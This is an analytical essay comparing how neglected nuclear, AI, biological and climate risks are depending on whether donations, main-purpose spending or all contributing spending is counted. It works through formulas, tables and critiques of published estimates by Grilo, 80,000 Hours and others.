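| Share that also lowers the risk | Total | Crowdedness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $2.8 billion | 3.1 |
| 1% | $9.5 billion | 2.0 |
| 5% | $39 billion | 0.8 |

Nobody knows the share, and the companies don't disclose it in their accounts. Even if it were only 1%, incidental spending would be more than three times the total that donors, governments and safety teams deliberately spend on AI safety.

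AI safety funding increasingly depends on the success of the AI industry. TNW argues that a fall in the value of AI companies would shrink the budget for scrutinising AI just when the need for it grew. It is plausible that the budget would shrink, since much of the expected money is in those companies' shares. But it is doubtful that the need would grow, because a fall in share prices would probably also slow the building of data centres.

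## Whether to count every payer or only philanthropy

Donors provide only about 1% of main-purpose spending on nuclear risk, so the cause looks very neglected if we count only donations, and much less neglected if we count every payer's spending. In the comments on Vasco Grilo's *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated?* (2024), two forum writers argued over which measure to use. The post compares nuclear war and AI as possible causes of human extinction and advises grantmakers who want to prevent extinction to focus on AI.

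Grilo puts the yearly chance of extinction from AI at 1.69 million times the chance from nuclear war. He estimates that spending on nuclear risk is $4.04 billion a year, about 35 times the $114 million he counts for AI safety research in 2023. Multiplying the two ratios, the extinction risk per dollar spent is about 60 million times higher for AI by these figures. Grilo's original AI figure was $79.8 million, which left out safety work at companies. He added that work after a commenter asked whether it was included.

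The commenter was Johannes Ackva, who leads climate research at Founders Pledge and posts as jackva. Ackva's main objection was that donors, companies and governments have different strengths and can't simply do each other's work. Governments spend a lot on nuclear risk, but civil society spends almost nothing, so "many obvious things are not done" and a new donor should find good projects easily. Ackva also called the nuclear figure a wild guess. An equally loose figure for AI, counting spending on officials who regulate technology, might also run to billions.

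Grilo replied that all the money should count because, other things equal, a problem that gets little from donors but a lot from governments is less pressing than one that gets little from either. Grilo accepted that public money is an imperfect substitute for donations, which makes the difference between two such problems smaller than their total funding suggests. But anyone who counts only one payer's money must also reduce the scale of the problem to the part that payer can solve.

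That last condition is correct, but people who quote philanthropic totals usually ignore it. Anyone who compares $30 million of donations with the total harm from a nuclear war is crediting donors with work that only governments can do, such as signing treaties or guarding plutonium stores.

### The share test

Grilo's condition can be turned into a test of whether a cause suits donors. Let donors spend P dollars a year out of a total T, and let s be the share of the solvable problem that depends on work only donors can fund. If returns are logarithmic in the donors' part and in everyone else's, then

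good done = k × [s × ln(P) + (1 − s) × ln(T − P)]

where k is a constant. An extra dollar from a donor is worth k × s/P. An average extra dollar, meaning one divided among the payers in the same proportions as existing spending, is worth k/T. So

value of a donor's dollar / value of an average dollar = s / (P/T)

A donor's dollar beats the average only if donors' share of the solvable problem is larger than their share of the spending.

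Donors' $30 million is 0.74% of Grilo's $4.04 billion total for spending on nuclear risk. Their money therefore does more good per dollar than the average if work that only donors can fund makes up more than 0.74% of the solvable part of the problem.

| Donors' share of what can be solved | Value of a donor's dollar, relative to the average |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.13 |
| 0.74% | 1 |
| 5% | 6.7 |
| 20% | 27 |

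80,000 Hours' *Nuclear weapons* now gives a discounted total of about $1 billion, which raises the threshold to 3%. With the undiscounted guess of $10 billion, the threshold falls to 0.3%. The undiscounted total is more consistent with the $30 million, which nobody has discounted for poorly aimed donations.

One way to estimate s is to imagine doubling the budgets. If doubling everybody's spending would solve 10% of a problem, and doubling donations alone would solve 0.2% of it, then s is 2%. In the nuclear case, the question is whether another $30 million from donors would achieve at least 1/135 as much as another $4.04 billion from all payers, which would make the donors' money at least as cost-effective.

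Donors probably pass the threshold of one hundredth. Todd points out that only philanthropists can fund some important work, such as lobbying, or policy proposals that shouldn't come from any one national government. Coefficient Giving thinks philanthropists are often better placed than businesses or governments to help people with little influence, and to back promising ideas that will probably fail. It would be surprising if such work made up less than a hundredth of what can be done about nuclear war. No one knows how far above the threshold it is, and the table shows that this matters a great deal.

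The test also shows why Grilo and Todd disagreed about the MacArthur Foundation's departure. Suppose the departure cut philanthropic spending from $47 million to $30 million. If all nuclear spending forms a single pool of $4.04 billion, the pool shrank by 0.4%, and the next dollar became about 0.4% more valuable. If donors fund separate work, the next donated dollar became 57% more valuable. The true increase is presumably between these figures, since a government could take over some of MacArthur's projects but not others.

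Donors' share of main-purpose spending is about 4–10% for climate change, 11% for biological risk and 70% for AI. The threshold for AI is hard to pass. Companies control how they train their models and governments can require tests, so an extra dollar of safety spending by either might well do more than another donated dollar. AI could still be a good cause for donors, because the threshold only compares payers within a cause. A donated dollar for AI could be worth less than the average dollar spent on AI risk and still be worth more than any dollar spent on nuclear risk.

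Comparing donations across causes requires an estimate of s, the share of the problem donors could solve, for each one. Ackva has said elsewhere that philanthropy for nuclear security is more than 100 times smaller than climate philanthropy, "which seems crazy to me". The figures are consistent with this, at about $30 million for nuclear security and $7 billion from foundations for climate. But if donors could solve a tenth as large a share of the nuclear problem as of the climate problem, the advantage of giving to nuclear security would shrink from roughly 230-fold to 23-fold, before accounting for any difference in the scale of the two problems.

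### Grants that redirect public money

Ackva thought the disagreement depended on grants that pay people to challenge, advise or lobby governments, which governments can't fund for themselves. Where governments spend heavily, many of the best grants will be of this kind. If extra public spending does little to reduce the risk but outsiders can influence that spending, a donor might even become more willing to give as the public budget grows.

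The value of such a grant is roughly

chance of success × money moved × (good per dollar in the new use − good per dollar in the old use)

Suppose a $1 million grant has a 5% chance of redirecting $100 million of the $2.5 billion that the United States spends on nonproliferation and related work. On average, it redirects $5 million. If the new use does 50% more good per dollar than the old one, the gain is equivalent to an extra $2.5 million spent on the old use, or 2.5 times the grant. If the public budget were a tenth of the size, the same grant might have a 5% chance of redirecting only $10 million, and the gain would be a quarter of the grant. The larger public budget therefore makes this grant more valuable, although it also makes the problem less neglected.

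The spending that could be redirected is far larger than donations. One-thousandth of the $118.8 billion that nuclear-armed states spend on their arsenals is about four times what philanthropists spend on nuclear risk.

Philanthropy appears to have influenced government policy before. Christian Ruhl, replying to Todd, credits MacArthur with supporting the programmes that eventually led to the Nunn-Lugar Act, under which the United States paid to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons, though Congress might have passed the act without MacArthur. Alexander Berger describes in the Stanford Social Innovation Review how a grant let Brian Hanlon, a US Forest Service employee, campaign full-time for more homes. Hanlon later founded a group that helped to pass a California law allowing apartment buildings near frequent public transport. People who work in philanthropy picked out these successes afterwards,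 so the examples show that advocacy can work but not how often it does.

Advocates also tend to count the money they move as if it had no other use. *10 of Founders Pledge's biggest grants* describes a $6.4 million grant to help governments adopt anti-poverty programmes that had done well in trials. Founders Pledge expected about 15 programmes to expand successfully and to attract up to $70 million, or 11 times the grant. But that money would otherwise have paid for something else. If the alternative had done 80% as much good, the gain would be worth $14 million, which is still a good result at about twice the grant.

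The chance of success is usually the weakest part of these estimates. The *Shallow Report on Nuclear War (Arsenal Limitation)*, from the Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research, evaluates lobbying for smaller nuclear arsenals. There is considerable uncertainty in its estimates of what a campaign would cost each year and how long it would take. Still, it concludes that the lobbying would beat GiveWell's recommended charities even if tractability were a thousand times lower than estimated. According to Grilo, the centre put the lobbying at 5,250 times as cost-effective as those charities. Grilo guesses the true figure is 1% of that, but still ranks this lobbying among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction from nuclear war. Grilo, who wanted to count every payer's money, therefore favours the sort of work that Ackva says only donors will fund.

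### When public money crowds out gifts

Donations can also be low because governments already pay for the work. When a health ministry starts paying for childhood vaccines, donors sensibly leave, which economists call crowding out. A later count of philanthropy then shows an apparent gap. In the share test, both P and s fall, and s may fall faster.

Suppose donors give $100 million a year to a vaccination campaign and can solve 10% of the problem's solvable part. The government then takes over most of the work. Donations drop to $10 million, and donors can now solve only 0.5%. The value of a donated dollar is proportional to s/P, the share donors can solve divided by the amount they give, so it has halved. Someone who looked only at the fall in donations would think the next gift had become ten times as valuable.

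Gifts can displace public money too. If a foundation pays for masks that a ministry was about to buy, the grant's real effect is whatever the ministry does with the money it saves.

It can be hard to tell whether philanthropy duplicates other people's spending, even for a single type of project. *Nuclear power advocacy an EA climate philanthropy mistake* covers a dispute over charities that promote nuclear energy. Critics say that industry and governments already promote it. Giving Green, which recommends climate charities, replies that companies have little reason to build public trust or to pay for research that might slow them down. Some of the groups it supports have opposed policies the industry wanted, including insurance against cost overruns on nuclear plants. The industry evidently wouldn't pay for that opposition, which is better evidence against duplication than a general claim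 that non-profits are different, though the work may still achieve little.

Government spending doesn't seem to explain the low level of nuclear philanthropy. Governments were spending billions on nuclear security long before the MacArthur Foundation left the field, and Ruhl's understanding is that the foundation left because of internal politics and changing priorities.

### Obvious projects left undone for good reasons

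Grilo was also unconvinced that projects left undone are a sign of neglect, because people may have rejected them for reasons an outsider can't see. Grilo argued that if the projects were so good, governments would fund them.

This argument is strong for only some work. A defence ministry that declines to buy a new sensor may have tested it and found that it doesn't work. But if the ministry doesn't fund its own critics, that isn't evidence of whether they are right. Governments also have little reason to pay for benefits that go mostly to foreigners or future generations. An unfunded project is more promising if its likely funders had a reason to refuse that is unrelated to how well it would work.

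Founders Pledge's *Three simple reasons why we think pro-nuclear climate philanthropy should (at least) triple* makes a similar distinction. Only 0.1–0.2% of climate philanthropy supports nuclear energy, but Founders Pledge accepts that this alone doesn't prove other donors are making a mistake, because the work might be "correctly underfunded". It has to argue that separately.

Asking people in the field is one check, but many of them depend on the money. When the charity adviser SoGive consulted experts in 2020 about replacing MacArthur's funding, several worked for organisations that relied on donations, and they tended to favour replacing it. A minority thought MacArthur had good reasons to leave. Ruhl replies that such criticism is often only about the foundation's last big programme, which was badly timed, partly because the United States withdrew from the Iran nuclear agreement in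 2018.

### Which boundary to use

Donors choosing between causes should start with main-purpose spending and the scale of the whole problem, then multiply the result by s/(P/T). This gives the same answer as counting only philanthropy and shrinking the scale, because

(k/T) × s/(P/T) = k × s/P

Starting from the full total makes the adjustment harder to forget. If s is 5% for nuclear risk, the adjustment is a factor of 6.7, or 1.7 points on the crowdedness scale. Replacing $4.04 billion with $30 million without changing the scale would multiply the result by 135 (4.3 points), which is 20 times too much. Donors who can't estimate s even roughly should use main-purpose spending to choose a cause. Philanthropic spending is more useful afterwards, for finding gaps between other donors' grants.

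A government should also count what everyone, including other governments, spends mainly to reduce each risk. Leaving out donations would hardly change its total for nuclear risk, but would remove about 70% of its total for AI risk. Before starting a programme, the government should check whether donors already fund the same work and would stop if the government funded it.

People choosing a career should usually use main-purpose spending too, because they can work for any of the payers. The *Nuclear weapons problem profile* says most opportunities to reduce nuclear risk are in government, research, communications and building the field. The philanthropic total matters more to someone who wants to work at a think tank or campaign group, partly because it affects whether there will be a job. Todd worried that MacArthur's exit would leave people with decades of experience unable to find work.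 Someone who plans to earn money and donate it should reason as a donor would.

For most other careers, personal fit could easily matter more than whether the comparison counts every payer or only philanthropy. 80,000 Hours gives up to four extra points for fit, equivalent to a hundredfold difference in impact, and says the top performers in a field often achieve 10 to 100 times as much as the median. A talented diplomat with no interest in computing may do more good on nuclear risk than on AI, whichever spending total is used.

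## How the ranking changes under consistent boundaries

Nuclear risk is the most neglected of the four causes if only donations count. AI risk is narrowly the most neglected if the count also includes what governments and companies spend mainly to reduce each risk. Climate change is the least neglected either way. The table gives the totals from the four counts, in billions of dollars a year.

| | Philanthropic | Main-purpose | Contributing |
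|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 0.03 (0.017–0.05), from 2014–21 data † | 2.9 (up to 10), mixed years †; 1 if discounted ‡ | 2.9–129, mostly 2025 † |
| AI | 1.5 (1.3–1.8), 2026 | 2.1 (1.6–3.2), 2026 † | 2.8–39, 2026 † |
| Biological | 1 (0.5–2), 2024 | 8.7 (up to 33), mostly 2025 †; 1–10 if discounted ‡ | 80–130, 2024 † |
| Climate | 7 from foundations (13–19 with individuals), 2024 | 200 (90–480), 2024 † | 2,008, 2024 |

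† A large gap, such as missing governments or a share that nobody has measured.
‡ A discounted figure.

The undiscounted totals give these crowdedness scores, where a higher score means a more neglected cause.

| | Philanthropic | Main-purpose | Contributing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 7.0 (1st) | 3.1 (2nd) | 3.1 to −0.2 (1st to 3rd) |
| AI | 3.6 (3rd) | 3.4 (1st) | 3.1 to 0.8 (1st or 2nd) |
| Biological | 4.0 (2nd) | 2.1 (3rd) | 0.2 to −0.2 (2nd or 3rd) |
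| Climate | 2.3 (4th) | −0.6 (4th) | −2.6 (4th) |

### Donations only

Donors give about 33 times as much to biosecurity as to nuclear risk, 50 times as much to AI safety and more than 200 times as much to climate change. Nuclear risk seems to be the least funded of the four under any of these estimates, since even its highest figure ($50 million) is a tenth of the lowest biosecurity figure ($500 million).

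Second and third place are much less certain. The AI total is only 1.5 times the biosecurity total, the two ranges overlap, and the biosecurity figure is two years older.

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a directory kept by a grantmaking platform, suggests the AI figure may be slightly low. Its entries for 2026 total $1.85 billion, compared with $1.79 billion for the list used in the AI count, before removing money that appears twice. The bulletin includes $100 million from the Astralis Foundation, which the other list left out, but $150 million less from Longview. It also describes Coefficient Giving's $1 billion as money for catastrophic risks in general, so part of it may be for biosecurity. Using $1.85 billion would lower AI's score only from 3.6 to 3.5.

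Nuclear risk also looks more neglected than AI risk by headcount, but the gap is smaller than for donations. 80,000 Hours finds about 70 staff at three of the largest nuclear charities, and guesses that another 30 people in the effective altruism community work on the problem. If 750 of the 1,100 people in AI safety in 2025 worked outside companies, as the earlier check assumed, AI safety had 7.5 times as many people as nuclear risk that year and about 17 times as much donated money. The nuclear headcount leaves out smaller charities, so the true ratio of people is probably lower.

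### Every payer

Governments pay for nearly all the deliberate work on nuclear risk, so including their spending multiplies the nuclear total by about 100. The AI total grows by only 40%, because donors provide most of it. AI therefore moves from third place to first.

Using Vasco Grilo's midpoint of $4.04 billion for nuclear spending lowers the nuclear score from 7.0 to 2.8, which reflects a roughly 135-fold increase in counted spending. AI risk, at 3.4, becomes more neglected than nuclear risk, but only by a factor of 1.9. On this estimate, nuclear risk would return to first place if AI spending passed $4.04 billion.

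| Nuclear total | Nuclear score | Growth in AI's $2.1 billion that would put nuclear risk first |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion, discounted ‡ | 4.0 | None, nuclear risk is already first |
| $2.9 billion, programmes counted | 3.1 | 1.4-fold |
| $3.9 billion, adding a Pentagon agency | 2.8 | 1.9-fold |
| $4.04 billion, Grilo's midpoint ‡ | 2.8 | 1.9-fold |
| $10 billion, guess for all governments | 2.0 | 4.8-fold |

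The nuclear count lists spending by the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency as unknown, but 80,000 Hours puts the agency's budget at around $1 billion. Adding all of that would overstate nuclear spending, since the agency also deals with chemical and biological weapons.

The comparison with $1 billion isn't fair, because 80,000 Hours reached that figure by cutting $10 billion by 90%, and nobody has discounted the AI total in the same way. Any cut of more than about 52% would put AI first again, and a 90% cut would reduce its total to $0.21 billion. Grilo's midpoint has a milder version of the same problem, because it comes from a range that 80,000 Hours had already discounted.

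AI's lead may not last long. Main-purpose spending on AI more than doubled between 2025 and 2026, and another year of the same growth would take it to about $4.6 billion. Much of the new money would probably come from donors who got rich from AI. The Next Web puts their projected giving at $37 billion a year, and about 5% of that would lift AI past Grilo's midpoint.

AI may even have lost its lead already if the count has missed a lot of public money. *A genealogy of AI safety* finds that government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023, but in the count here governments spend roughly $150 million a year, a tenth of what donors give. Some of the difference could come from one method recording the whole budget of a multi-year programme at once. If governments matched the donors' $1.5 billion, the AI total would be about $3.5 billion, which is more than the total for the nuclear programmes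 counted so far but less than Grilo's midpoint.

### Climate change in last place

Climate change is the least neglected cause under all three boundaries. For main-purpose spending, this holds despite the uncertainty in the totals, because the lowest climate figure is $90 billion and the highest for any other cause is $33 billion.

AI risk is most likely to move out of last place when only donations are counted. AI philanthropy would have to grow 4.7-fold to match the $7 billion from climate foundations, but it has roughly tripled in the past year.

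Under the widest boundary, biological risk is the only cause that could plausibly overtake climate change, and only if a large part of ordinary health care counted as protection against pandemics. The world spends about $10 trillion a year on health, and a fifth of that would have to count to match the $2,008 billion for climate. A tenth would slightly exceed the lowest extra-cost figure for climate, $929 billion.

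AI and nuclear risk can't be ranked under that boundary, because both totals depend on what share of broader spending reduces each risk, and nobody knows those shares. If 1% of big technology companies' capital spending also makes AI safer, the AI total is $9.5 billion. Nuclear risk would then be less neglected than AI risk if more than about 6% of spending on nuclear arsenals makes war less likely.

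### Which choices move the order

The tests below change one choice at a time.

| Choice | Total, $ billion | Score | Effect on the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear: all payers (Grilo's midpoint) instead of donors | 0.03 → 4.04 | 7.0 → 2.8 | Falls behind AI if AI also counts all payers |
| Nuclear: discounted instead of counted total | 2.9 → 1 | 3.1 → 4.0 | Moves ahead of AI |
| AI: 2024 instead of 2026, donations only | 1.5 → 0.25 | 3.6 → 5.2 | Moves ahead of biological risk |
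| AI: 2024 instead of 2026, main-purpose | 2.1 → 0.6 | 3.4 → 4.4 | None, but a larger lead |
| AI: without company safety teams | 2.1 → 1.65 | 3.4 → 3.6 | None |
| Climate: lowest extra cost instead of full investment | 2,008 → 929 | −2.6 → −1.9 | None |

The choice of payers affects the ranking most. It changes the nuclear score by more than four points, while no other test changes any score by as much as two. It also changes the rank of every cause except climate change.

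The ranking also depends on the year. The AI figures for 2024 are rough, because no source used here gives a full total. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million that year, and Longview directed less than $30 million. Manifund puts the Survival and Flourishing Fund's total across all its causes at $41 million. Adding smaller funders brings the AI total to about $250 million. The main-purpose figure also includes $150 million from governments, the same as in later years, and a guess of $200 million for companies.

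Using an earlier year would also change which risk ranks first. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites an estimate that donors in the effective altruism community gave about $40 million for AI in 2019, compared with $49.8 million from foundations for nuclear issues. AI was therefore probably the more neglected of the two, even when counting only donations. Since then, the nuclear total has fallen and the AI total has grown more than 30-fold.

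Leaving out company safety teams hardly matters, because they spend only $450 million by this count. Even if they spent $1.1 billion, the top of the range, the AI total including them would be about $2.75 billion, just short of the $2.9 billion for nuclear risk.

The computing that those teams use could matter more. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how the company divides its computing power between kinds of work. Safety work took about 6% of its research and development computing in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). If other companies used the same share, safety work would account for $0.8 billion a year once the industry's research computing reached only about $13 billion. Adding that $0.8 billion would bring spending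 on AI risk level with spending on the nuclear programmes counted so far, assuming that the estimate for safety teams includes little of this computing.

The threshold is low for an industry in which four companies plan up to $740 billion of capital spending this year. Matching the $10 billion guess for nuclear risk would be much harder, since it would take about $130 billion of research computing.

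One week at one company is weak evidence, though, and Anthropic may put more of its computing into safety than its rivals do. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) estimates that the people working on AI safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight. That is consistent with the few hundred people assumed in the AI count, but a small team can still use a lot of computing.

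Counting only the extra cost of climate investment does not change the ranking, because even the lowest figure for that cost is about seven times the largest total for any other cause.

### When a changed rank changes the priority

A cause can fall in the neglectedness ranking and still be the best place for the next dollar. With logarithmic returns, the value of that dollar is proportional to

(scale × solvability) / spending

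so one cause beats another if its advantage in scale and solvability is larger than the ratio of its spending to the other's.

Suppose two causes appear to receive the same funding, but a researcher then finds that one receives ten times as much as the other. Its next dollar now looks a tenth as valuable as before. The ranking changes only if that cause was ahead on scale and solvability combined, but by less than tenfold.

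Counting spending differently changes which of two causes ranks higher only if one cause's advantage in scale and solvability lies between the old spending ratio and the new one. Donors spend 50 times as much on AI risk as on nuclear risk, while all payers together spend about 0.7 times as much. Whose spending is counted therefore affects the ranking for someone who thinks AI risk is 10 times as important as nuclear risk, taking scale and solvability together, but not for someone who thinks it is 1,000 times as important.

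Grilo is in the second group. Grilo puts AI's extinction risk at 1.69 million times that of nuclear war, so the nuclear spending figure, which Grilo and Johannes Ackva were arguing about, can't alter the conclusion even if it changes 135-fold.

The comparison would change if the nuclear estimate were too low. One commenter on *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated* points out that a risk estimate should average over the possibility that the model is wrong. If there is a 10% chance that the true risk is above 0.001%, the estimate should be at least 0.0001%, however low the model's result is. A yearly nuclear war risk of 0.0001% would be a tenth of Grilo's figure for AI. That ratio of 10 falls between 0.7 and 50, so the ranking would again depend on which payers are counted. Grilo replied that the nuclear estimate already allowed for unknown causes of extinction and would stay extremely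 low.

All of this assumes one solvability score for each cause, whichever spending total is used. If a researcher correctly recalculates solvability for each total, the choice of total cancels out, as explained earlier.

### An example with two estimates of nuclear risk

Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, estimates that risk over the next century at 10% from AI and 0.1% from nuclear war. Shulman and Thornley use both figures in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* Experts in a forecasting tournament were more worried than Ord about nuclear war. Their median estimate, which 80,000 Hours lists beside his, was a 0.55% chance that nuclear war leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive by 2100.

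Keeping Ord's 10% for AI and assuming equal solvability, the two nuclear estimates give different answers.

| Nuclear estimate | AI risk / nuclear risk | AI's advantage per dollar, donations only | AI's advantage per dollar, all payers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 0.1% | 100 | 2 | About 140 |
| Tournament experts, 0.55% | 18 | 0.4 | About 25 |

Whether the choice of payers changes the ranking depends on which estimate of the risk of nuclear war is used, and the two estimates differ by a factor of 5.5. With Ord's estimate, the next dollar does more good on AI risk whichever payers are counted. With the experts' estimate, it does more good on nuclear risk if only donations are counted, but more on AI risk if spending by all payers is counted.

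The donations-only results also favour nuclear risk too much if donors can solve a smaller share of that problem than of the AI problem. Each result would need the adjustment for donors' share described in the previous section.

The ranking also depends on how one averages the experts' answers. The geometric mean of the same group's odds gives a risk of 0.08% instead of 0.55%. AI risk is 125 times the lower figure, so AI then ranks higher under both boundaries.

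The example takes one risk estimate from Ord and the other from the tournament experts. This is a weakness, because they define the catastrophe differently and the experts might also disagree with Ord about AI. It would be better to take both estimates from the same people.

The experts' figure covers only near-extinction, so it may also understate the long-term harm. A commenter on *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated* argues that most of the existential risk from nuclear weapons is indirect, because a war could trigger the release of biological weapons or leave a dictatorship in charge when powerful AI arrives. Including these effects would reduce AI's advantage further. The commenter still favours spending less than 1% as much on nuclear risk as on AI at the margin, because the AI risks seem larger, more tractable and more neglected.

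The choice of harm can affect the ranking more than the choice of expert. Shulman and Thornley consider any catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people, and they assume that a full-scale nuclear war would do so. Ord puts the chance of such a war over the next century at 5%, while Shulman and Thornley put it at around 3%. With Ord's figure, AI risk is only twice as large as nuclear risk. Nuclear risk then ranks higher by a factor of 25 if only donations are counted, but AI risk ranks higher by a factor of nearly 3 if spending from all sources is counted.

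A threefold advantage is worth only about one point, which 80,000 Hours would treat as a close call. Even the 25-fold advantage in the table is worth only 2.8 points. It would disappear if doubling the nuclear effort solved 25 times as large a share of the nuclear problem as doubling the AI effort solved of the AI problem. Only the roughly 140-fold advantage, worth 4.3 points, exceeds the four-point margin.

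If only donations count, the next dollar would do about as much good against biological risk as against nuclear risk. Ord puts the existential risk from engineered pandemics at 3%, which is 30 times the figure for nuclear war, and donors give about 33 times as much to biosecurity as to reducing nuclear risk. If spending by all payers counts, biosecurity receives only about three times as much as nuclear risk, and its next dollar would do about ten times as much good.

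## Checking comparisons that others have published

The checklist for making a comparison also works for checking one, but the reader has to infer the author's choices from the units, notes and sources. The three comparisons below all find that AI or pandemics get far less money than a longer-established cause. Each uses different rules for what counts as spending on each cause, and correcting this shrinks the gaps a great deal but overturns few of the conclusions.

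### Climate finance and worst-case pandemics

In its 2026 chapter on ranking world problems, 80,000 Hours argues that pandemics are much more neglected than climate change. It puts total climate finance at $1.6 trillion and says that spending "aimed at reducing the chance of worst-case pandemics is probably under $10 billion". By these figures, total climate finance is more than 160 times as large.

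The climate total is undiscounted, while the pandemic total is a discounted figure. The undiscounted pandemic total, $130 billion, is in a note.

| What is compared | Climate, $ billion | Biological, $ billion | Ratio | Gap in crowdedness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two totals in the text | 1,600 | Under 10, discounted | Over 160 | Over 4.4 |
| All spending, undiscounted | 1,600 | 130 | 12 | 2.2 |
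| Philanthropy | 6–10 | 1 | 6–10 | 1.6–2.0 |
| Main-purpose, as counted earlier | 200 | 8.7 | 23 | 2.7 |

Only the mismatched ratio meets the four-point margin that 80,000 Hours requires before relying on a ranking. The chapter does give the philanthropic figures in the same sentence as the mismatched pair, so a careful reader can work out a matched ratio without opening the notes.

Comparing two discounted totals would also be fair, but nobody has discounted climate finance by how much it lowers the chance of extreme warming. The ratio could be well above 12 if much of the money still counted after such a discount, and would be lower if very little did.

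In the note, 80,000 Hours claims only that pandemics are "at least five times more neglected than climate change", however one makes the comparison. This holds for philanthropy and for all spending. With the pandemic total at $10 billion, it would hold even if 97% of climate finance were irrelevant, since the remaining 3% is about $50 billion. The claim fails only if the main-purpose totals are both at the unfavourable ends of their ranges, $90 billion for climate and $33 billion for biological risk, which gives a ratio of 2.7.

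The chapter's chart is better than its text. It shows $100 billion for climate change, $10 billion for catastrophic pandemics and $1 billion for AI alignment and control. According to another note, these are order-of-magnitude estimates of government and grant funding only, so they exclude the "$1 trillion-plus in climate finance". The note also gives the pandemic and AI figures as upper estimates, which works against the chapter's argument. All three are within roughly a factor of two of the main-purpose totals counted earlier.

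80,000 Hours also applies the matching rule correctly in a note comparing foreign aid with American welfare spending. It leaves private donations out of the aid total because including them would mean also counting Americans' donations to poor Americans in the welfare total.

### Researchers, dollars and a missing nuclear figure

The chapter's text gives the number of people researching AI alignment and control, about 1,000, instead of the amount spent. It calls that number tiny compared with the hundreds of billions of dollars invested each year in more powerful AI and the "millions of people working on climate change or global health".

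Neither comparison measures neglect well. Investment in more powerful AI raises risk, so it belongs under scale rather than neglect. The millions presumably include people who install solar panels or work in clinics, while the 1,000 are specialists. The note behind that figure lists about 600 technical and 500 non-technical staff. At the $400,000 to $860,000 per person used in the earlier headcount check, 1,000 people would cost $0.4–0.9 billion a year. That fits the chart's $1 billion, and the chart is the better source for a comparison with other causes.

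The chapter also says that AI risks receive less than 1% as much investment as global health. If AI risks receive $1 billion, this is true if global health receives more than $100 billion. If they receive the $2.1 billion counted for 2026, global health would have to receive more than $210 billion, about what rich countries' governments gave in foreign aid for all purposes in 2024. The statement would then be true only if the global health total includes money besides aid, such as poorer countries' own health budgets.

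The 80,000 Hours chapter calls pandemics "far more neglected" than both large-scale nuclear war and extreme climate change, but it gives no figure for nuclear spending, and the earlier counts contradict the nuclear comparison. By those counts, biosecurity gets more than nuclear risk, both from donors and from all payers together. The discounted totals don't make pandemics look more neglected either. Even under the widest boundary, which counts every dollar spent on nuclear arsenals as protection, the two causes get about the same amount.

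Using the figure of under $100 million for the most effective work against the worst pandemics could make the statement correct, but it would compare the best part of one field with nearly everything useful in the other. A fair comparison would also count only the most effective nuclear work, such as reducing the risk of war between great powers, and that total would be much smaller too.

### Grilo's ratio of nuclear to AI spending

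Vasco Grilo first estimated that spending on nuclear war risk was 50.6 times spending on AI risk, and later revised the ratio to 35.4. Both estimates use $4.04 billion for nuclear risk. The AI total rose from $79.8 million to $114 million when Grilo added about $32 million from companies and $2 million from individual donors.

Grilo states the ratio backwards in a sentence that describes "annual spending on decreasing extinction risk from AI" as 35.4 times the nuclear amount, but the calculation beside it divides the nuclear total by the AI total. The rest of the argument uses the ratio correctly, so this is only a slip in wording. Still, anyone who quoted the sentence alone would report that AI safety received more money.

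The two totals differ in at least three ways. The nuclear figure is for 2020 and the AI figure is for 2023. The AI figure covers only research on risks from advanced AI, while the nuclear figure comes from a profile that covered diplomacy, military and intelligence work, and international inspectors. The nuclear figure includes governments in general, but the only government body named in the AI figure is the US National Science Foundation.

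Johannes Ackva objected that an AI total counted as broadly as the nuclear one could also reach billions. Grilo called this a good point, but guessed that the relevant government spending on AI was still small and would become very significant within a few years or decades.

The discount applied to the nuclear figure probably doesn't make a narrow AI figure the right match, though Grilo could also reply that it does. The discount reduced $10 billion or more to a range of $1–10 billion, and restricting AI to research probably removes a larger share.

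| Nuclear total | AI total | Nuclear / AI |
|---|---|---|
| $4.04 billion | $79.8 million, research, without companies | 50.6 |
| $4.04 billion | $114 million, with companies and individuals | 35.4 |
| $4.04 billion | $0.6 billion, main-purpose, 2024 | 6.7 |
| $4.04 billion | $2.1 billion, main-purpose, 2026 | 1.9 |
| $2.9 billion, programmes counted | $2.1 billion | 1.4 |
| $10 billion, guess for all governments | $2.1 billion | 4.8 |
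| $1 billion, newer discounted figure | $2.1 billion | 0.5 |

The fifth and sixth rows are the fairest, because neither side is discounted. They put nuclear spending at 1.4 to 4.8 times AI spending.

The AI total is now in the billions, as Ackva suggested it might be, but mostly because donors have given much more. The wider count for 2024 was about five times Grilo's figure for 2023, partly because giving grew during that year. The count has since grown by a further factor of 3.5.

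There is also a subtler problem with the $4.04 billion. It is the mean of Grilo's lognormal distribution, whose median is $3.16 billion. With logarithmic returns, the next dollar is worth a/R, so the quantity to average is 1/R, not R. For this distribution,

mean of R = $3.16bn × 1.28 = $4.04bn

1 / (mean of 1/R) = $3.16bn / 1.28 = $2.48bn

The second figure is the right one for judging the value of an extra dollar, and using it lowers the ratio from 35.4 to about 22. Allowing for uncertainty in the AI total would lower that total too, which would raise the ratio again.

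Even so, AI has far more risk per dollar than nuclear under Grilo's extinction estimates. The gap falls from 60-million-fold to 3.2-million-fold with a spending ratio of 1.9, and to about 34,000-fold if only donations count. Ackva also expected the basic point to stand.

But Grilo has since come to prefer expected deaths as a measure for work that aims to save lives, and finds it unclear by that measure whether AI or nuclear risk is more pressing. The comparison is close enough that an 18-fold change in the spending ratio, from 35 to 1.9, could easily decide which risk ranks higher.

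### The forum answer with a 10,000-fold gap

According to an answer on the Effective Altruism Forum, the gap between funding for climate change and AI safety is "around 10,000x". The answer's figures are $140 million for Open Philanthropy's AI risk grants "over all time" and about $500 billion a year for climate-related financing, the latter credited to *Nature*. The answer must be several years old, since Open Philanthropy's total had reached $330 million by 2023.

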